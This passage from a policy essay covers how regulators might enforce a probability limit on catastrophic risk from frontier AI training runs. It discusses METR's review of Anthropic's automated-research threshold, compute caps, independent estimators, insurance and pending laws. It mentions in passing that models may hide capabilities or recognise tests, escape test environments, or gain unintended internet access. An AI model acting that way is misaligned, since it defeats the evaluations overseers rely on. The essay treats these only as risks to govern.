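METR had much better access when it examined the section on automated research, which concerns AI speeding up AI development. The threshold is progress twice as fast as before AI assistance. Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its autonomy tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore based its February verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

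In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of METR's work, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

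In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a company should set an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger.

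Evidence since July further suggests that the threshold has been crossed. Brinsa reports that METR, in its October assessment, estimated that scores on a combined index of ability tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

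A company that decides on capabilities rather than risk must still choose which estimate to use and who has the burden of proof. With an estimate of 1.9 and a range of 1.5 to 2.8, the company is below the threshold by its central estimate but above it by the upper end. Because the threshold falls within the range, the company can't show that it is still below, and critics can't show that it is above. The upper end is the better choice here because an early warning should come too soon rather than too late.

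### The dispute over capability thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, objects that frameworks of this kind imply unjustified confidence. Pairing each dangerous capability with a test and a safeguard suggests that the company knows which capabilities are dangerous, can detect them in time and has safeguards that will work. Anthropic's missing filters and unnoticed internet access are evidence that companies can be wrong about safeguards and detection. The objection is strongest for loss of control, because a model might hide the capability being tested for.

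Developers and the Frontier Model Forum reply that capabilities are at least easier to measure than risk. A company can run the same tests on every model and prepare safeguards before it needs them, without estimating how many people would attempt an attack. The argument over automated research supports this view. METR could challenge Anthropic's judgement because the company had committed to a specific number, a factor of two, whereas nobody could show in the same way that a risk was no longer "low".

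But a measurable threshold can still be set too low or too high. A doubling of research speed might be harmless, or it might come too late to serve as a warning, and only an estimate of the resulting risk could show which. Koessler and colleagues therefore want capability thresholds to be based on a risk threshold.

A limit of 5 in a million looks far more precise than a test score, so the institute's objection could apply to it even more strongly. Whether it does depends on how the regulator uses the limit. If the regulator accepts the developer's estimate of 1 in 10 million at face value, the limit does give false confidence. If the regulator also counts the chance that the safety argument is wrong, a developer that can't justify its confidence fails to meet the limit and can't start the run.

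## Enforcing a limit

A limit can stop a dangerous run only if the regulator learns about the run in time, gets a risk estimate it can trust, and has the power to refuse permission. The regulator also needs a penalty large enough to deter companies from going ahead without permission.

### Finding out about a run

Regulators can learn about most runs by requiring developers to report them. In the EU, a company has to notify the European Commission when a model meets the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It gives signatories four weeks from this notice to complete a safety framework.

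A developer that wants to avoid the limit won't report its run, but it may find the chips hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty. Governments would track new AI chips from the factory and look for existing ones using supply records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

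The table shows roughly what a developer would have to hide during a 90-day run. It assumes that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, costs about $31,000 and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Operations in the run | Chips | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $100 million | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | $10 million | 0.45 megawatts |

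The largest of these runs uses as much power as about 37,000 American homes, so investigators would have a good chance of noticing it. The smallest could fit in an office building. A developer could spread the smallest run across 20 sites with 16 chips each, all within the treaty's limit, though training over the internet would probably be slower.

Inspectors can find chips without knowing what they are used for. Under the treaty, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder to tell, because much of the computation goes into running the model on tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Chip records also could not show whether a run's risk was 5 in a million or 5 in a thousand.

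Companies may also avoid the rules by splitting a run. California's SB 53 adds together the stages of one model's training, so dividing a run that way doesn't help. Under a per-run limit, though, four subsidiaries could each apply for a risk of 5 in a million for parts of the same project, so a regulator would have to add up the runs of companies with the same owner. SB 53's revenue test for large developers leaves out a well-funded laboratory with few sales. Anthropic (2026) has proposed also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

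It is harder to stop companies from moving their training abroad. The EU's rules apply to any model a company puts on the EU market, wherever it was trained, but a company could train a model elsewhere and keep it for its own use. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A national limit may therefore delay a dangerous model without preventing it, although even six months could be useful for safety work.

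### Why a safe result proves little

Once a regulator knows about a run, it needs a way to check the developer's risk estimate. It can't do this by waiting to see what happens, because even a run with a 1 in 20 risk ends safely 95% of the time. Suppose the regulator starts out thinking that a risk of 1 in a million and a risk of 1 in 20 are equally likely. After one safe run, the chance that the risk was 1 in 20 falls only from 50% to 49%. Even after 20 safe runs with the same risk, that chance is still 26%.

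Suppose instead that a developer estimates its risk at 5 in a million, and the regulator thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true figure is 1 in 20. If the run then causes a catastrophe, the chance that the developer's estimate was wrong rises to about 91%, but only after more than 50 people have died.

So if a developer understates its risk, probably no one will ever prove it. The developer can understate it without lying, by choosing the optimistic end of the range for each assumption.

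### Independent estimators

An outside estimator has less to gain from a low figure, unless the developer chooses and pays them. Suppose a run's true risk is above the limit, but each of five honest estimators independently has a 30% chance of underestimating it enough for the run to pass. If the regulator assigns one at random, the run has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can consult all five and submit the lowest estimate, the chance rises to 83%.

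Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which Politico published in October, is open to this objection. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) objects that evaluators could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

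The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, would have the government license evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a more recent draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. It also warns that an agency can enforce an approval requirement only to the extent that it has the staff and tools to assess every frontier release.

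METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks much of this discussion is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on the test. Limiting the risk confidently is hard even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. She also finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove.

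Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly to the company. Companies want to protect trade secrets, which limits what investigators can publish. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published its methods but not the prompts it used.

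Her argument is a serious problem for a limit of 5 in a million, since five independent estimators using the same poor method could all make the same mistake. But auditors can check many facts without a settled method for estimating risk. For example, an auditor could have discovered that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off. A regulator could start by requiring audits of such facts and publication of the reasoning behind each estimate, then give the estimates more weight as methods improve.

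### Scoring forecasts of smaller events

A regulator could also test estimators on events that happen often enough to be counted. These might include a model escaping a test environment, users getting past a safeguard, or a hired security team stealing a copy of the weights. Each would be a step towards catastrophe in the developer's risk model.

The Brier score is a simple way to score such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports q, the average score is:

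(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster gets the lowest (best) average score by reporting p honestly. If the chance of an escape is 60%, a developer that reports 60% scores 0.24 on average, and one that reports 10% scores 0.49.

Scoring catastrophe forecasts directly would give developers almost no incentive to report risk accurately. If a developer reported a risk of 1 in a million when the true risk was 1 in 1,000, its average score would be worse by only about one millionth.

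Scores on smaller events can still affect the catastrophe estimate. Suppose a developer's fault tree gives a 5% chance that a skilled team will get past its safeguards, and 15 out of 60 teams succeed. The regulator can replace 5% with 25%. The estimated risk from that route then rises fivefold, from 4 in a million to 20 in a million, and the run no longer meets the limit.

The later steps are still uncertain, because no one can count how often a successful theft or escape leads to more than 50 deaths. A developer also scores better when it misses its own incidents, and Anthropic missed its models' unintended internet access until a later review. Compulsory reporting only partly solves this, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the California Assembly Privacy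 and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Insurance and liability

Insurance gives someone other than the developer a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately. If a run has a 5 in a million chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $5,000. At a risk of 5 in 1,000, it is $5 million. An insurer that suspected the higher risk would refuse to sell the policy for a few thousand dollars, so the regulator could learn something about the risk from the price.

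In his AI Frontiers article *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory liability insurance. He thinks auditors have a conflict of interest when developers choose them, whereas insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments.

An insurer can underestimate a rare risk for a long time without finding out. If it charges too little to cover a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, it still makes a profit in 999 years out of 1,000. Bankruptcy also limits its losses. Suppose an attack would do $10 trillion of damage, but the developer and its insurer could pay only $100 billion. They would have a financial reason to consider only 1% of the expected harm.

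Carpenter proposes requiring insurers to estimate losses from the most severe AI risks before any disaster happens, as the US government has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers could, for instance, all estimate the losses from the same cyberattack on hospitals. If their estimates varied widely, the government would know that nobody understood the danger well. The estimates would help a regulator set limits for accidents of different sizes, but would not by themselves show how likely a particular training run was to cause such an attack.

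Liability makes the developer pay for the harm directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophes, under which victims would not have to prove the developer was careless. This removes the argument over whether the developer's estimate was reasonable, but the developer may still be unable to pay. The institute acknowledges that a single failure could cause more harm than any victim or insurer could absorb.

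Some proposals would instead limit developers' liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill under which frontier developers would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it. Such a law would remove much of a developer's financial reason to avoid the accidents that a risk limit is supposed to prevent.

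### Refusing, stopping and punishing

A regulator with a trustworthy estimate still needs the power to act on it before training begins. Most powers in recent proposals apply later or only in an emergency. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

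A training run's risk could be 200 times the illustrative limit without meeting that test. If a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, the catastrophe is neither likely nor imminent when training starts. A power that requires imminent danger can stop a model already out of control, but it can't enforce a limit on small probabilities.

The draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Independent courts protect companies from political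 abuse, but a judge without a numerical limit would have to decide in each case how much risk was too much. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part of the draft that would override state laws.

Stopping a run partway is expensive and leaves partly trained weights behind. If 32,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost about $1.5 million a day. A developer would have a strong incentive to argue for continuing, so a regulator should decide as much as it can before the run starts.

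Fines have to be large because false estimates are hard to detect. The July bill would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Suppose a false estimate lets a company start a run worth $1 billion, the violation lasts 100 days, and the government has a 10% chance of discovering it. The maximum fine would be $100 million, but the expected cost to the company would be $10 million, or 1% of its gain. The fine would have to be $10 billion to cancel out the whole gain.

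A regulator could instead refuse the company's next application, which might cost the company more than any fine and wouldn't require proof that it lied. For example, the regulator could suspend the permission of any developer whose forecasts of smaller events were consistently too low. Protecting whistleblowers would also help by raising the chance of discovering a deliberate lie.

### The law in December 2026

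Several laws and proposals specify how severe a harm must be, but none is known to set a maximum probability. Most describe the acceptable probability with an adjective rather than a number.

| Rule | Status | Harm | In place of a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code | "Systemic risk", with no death toll | "Acceptable" |
| California's SB 53 | Law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
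| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Catastrophic harms | "Unreasonable" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent |

The EU has the legal elements of a risk limit. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The Code requires companies to estimate each systemic risk, describe and justify their criteria for accepting it, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. In Commitment 4 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), companies also promise to use these criteria to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release and use.

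However, the companies choose the criteria. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. Companies must define these tiers in advance, so they can't simply raise their tolerance when a model is ready for release. Alongside its tiers, one company could set a limit of 5 in a million, while another could set 5 in a thousand. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and allows lighter tests earlier, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation.

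SB 53 also relies on companies' own thresholds. Companies must publish how they identify dangerous capabilities, and the state can hold them to what they publish. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

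New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have gone further by prohibiting the release or use of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

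No comparable federal law exists. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Members of Congress have proposed three main bills. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

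The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, the official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* covers both the development and deployment of frontier AI, so Congress has at least considered oversight that starts before release.

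The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling training itself. Companies would have to show that their models meet government safety standards before using them internally or releasing them. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, such as computing power. A regulator could use this power to refuse a very large run, but the limit would apply to capabilities or computation, not to the probability of harm.

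*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the illustrative rate of 20 runs a year, developers would start 30 more frontier runs in that time.

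### Rules that need no probability

A regulator could avoid most disputes over risk estimates by limiting training compute, which is easier to measure. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

This cap is much easier to enforce than a risk limit. Inspectors can estimate a run's computation from the number of chips and how long the chips were used for training. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two, a run of 10^25 operations is still clearly over the cap. Careful forecasters, by contrast, disagreed about the total risk from AI by a factor of about 170. A company also can't bring a run under the cap by making more optimistic assumptions about attackers.

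A fixed cap on training compute is less accurate than judging the risk of each run. A run of 2 × 10^24 operations to help design medicines would be illegal even if experts thought it harmless, while a run of 5 × 10^21 operations on virus design would not need approval. The cap would also prohibit new runs on the scale of existing models that are well behind the frontier, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they chose a low cap because they consider setting it too high a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Someone still has to judge the risk when setting the cap, but not for each run.

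Better algorithms would weaken this cap, as they would any compute threshold, so the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Interviews and whistleblowers would help detect violations. The research restrictions are much harder to enforce than the cap, because developing a new training method doesn't require 32,000 chips.

Inspection during a run is more precise than a cap, because inspectors can respond to what they find. They could check whether the developer is following its approved plan, whether its safeguards are working and whether the model is improving much faster than forecast. They could pause a run after a failed test without first agreeing on whether the risk was 4 or 40 in a million. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could do some of this work if their authority extended to training.

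Inspectors can still miss dangers that they don't know how to test for, or that a model hides because it recognises the test. Their checks also don't limit the total risk from all runs. If 200 runs pass inspection but each carries an unnoticed risk of 50 in a million, the total risk is about 1 in 100, ten times the illustrative budget.

International inspections would also require companies to reveal valuable secrets to foreign governments. Felix Choussat, also writing in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to each other's major AI companies now, without waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible. Each government would have to accept that the other's inspectors might learn how to build better models. Each would still need to track chips to find any laboratory the other had not declared.
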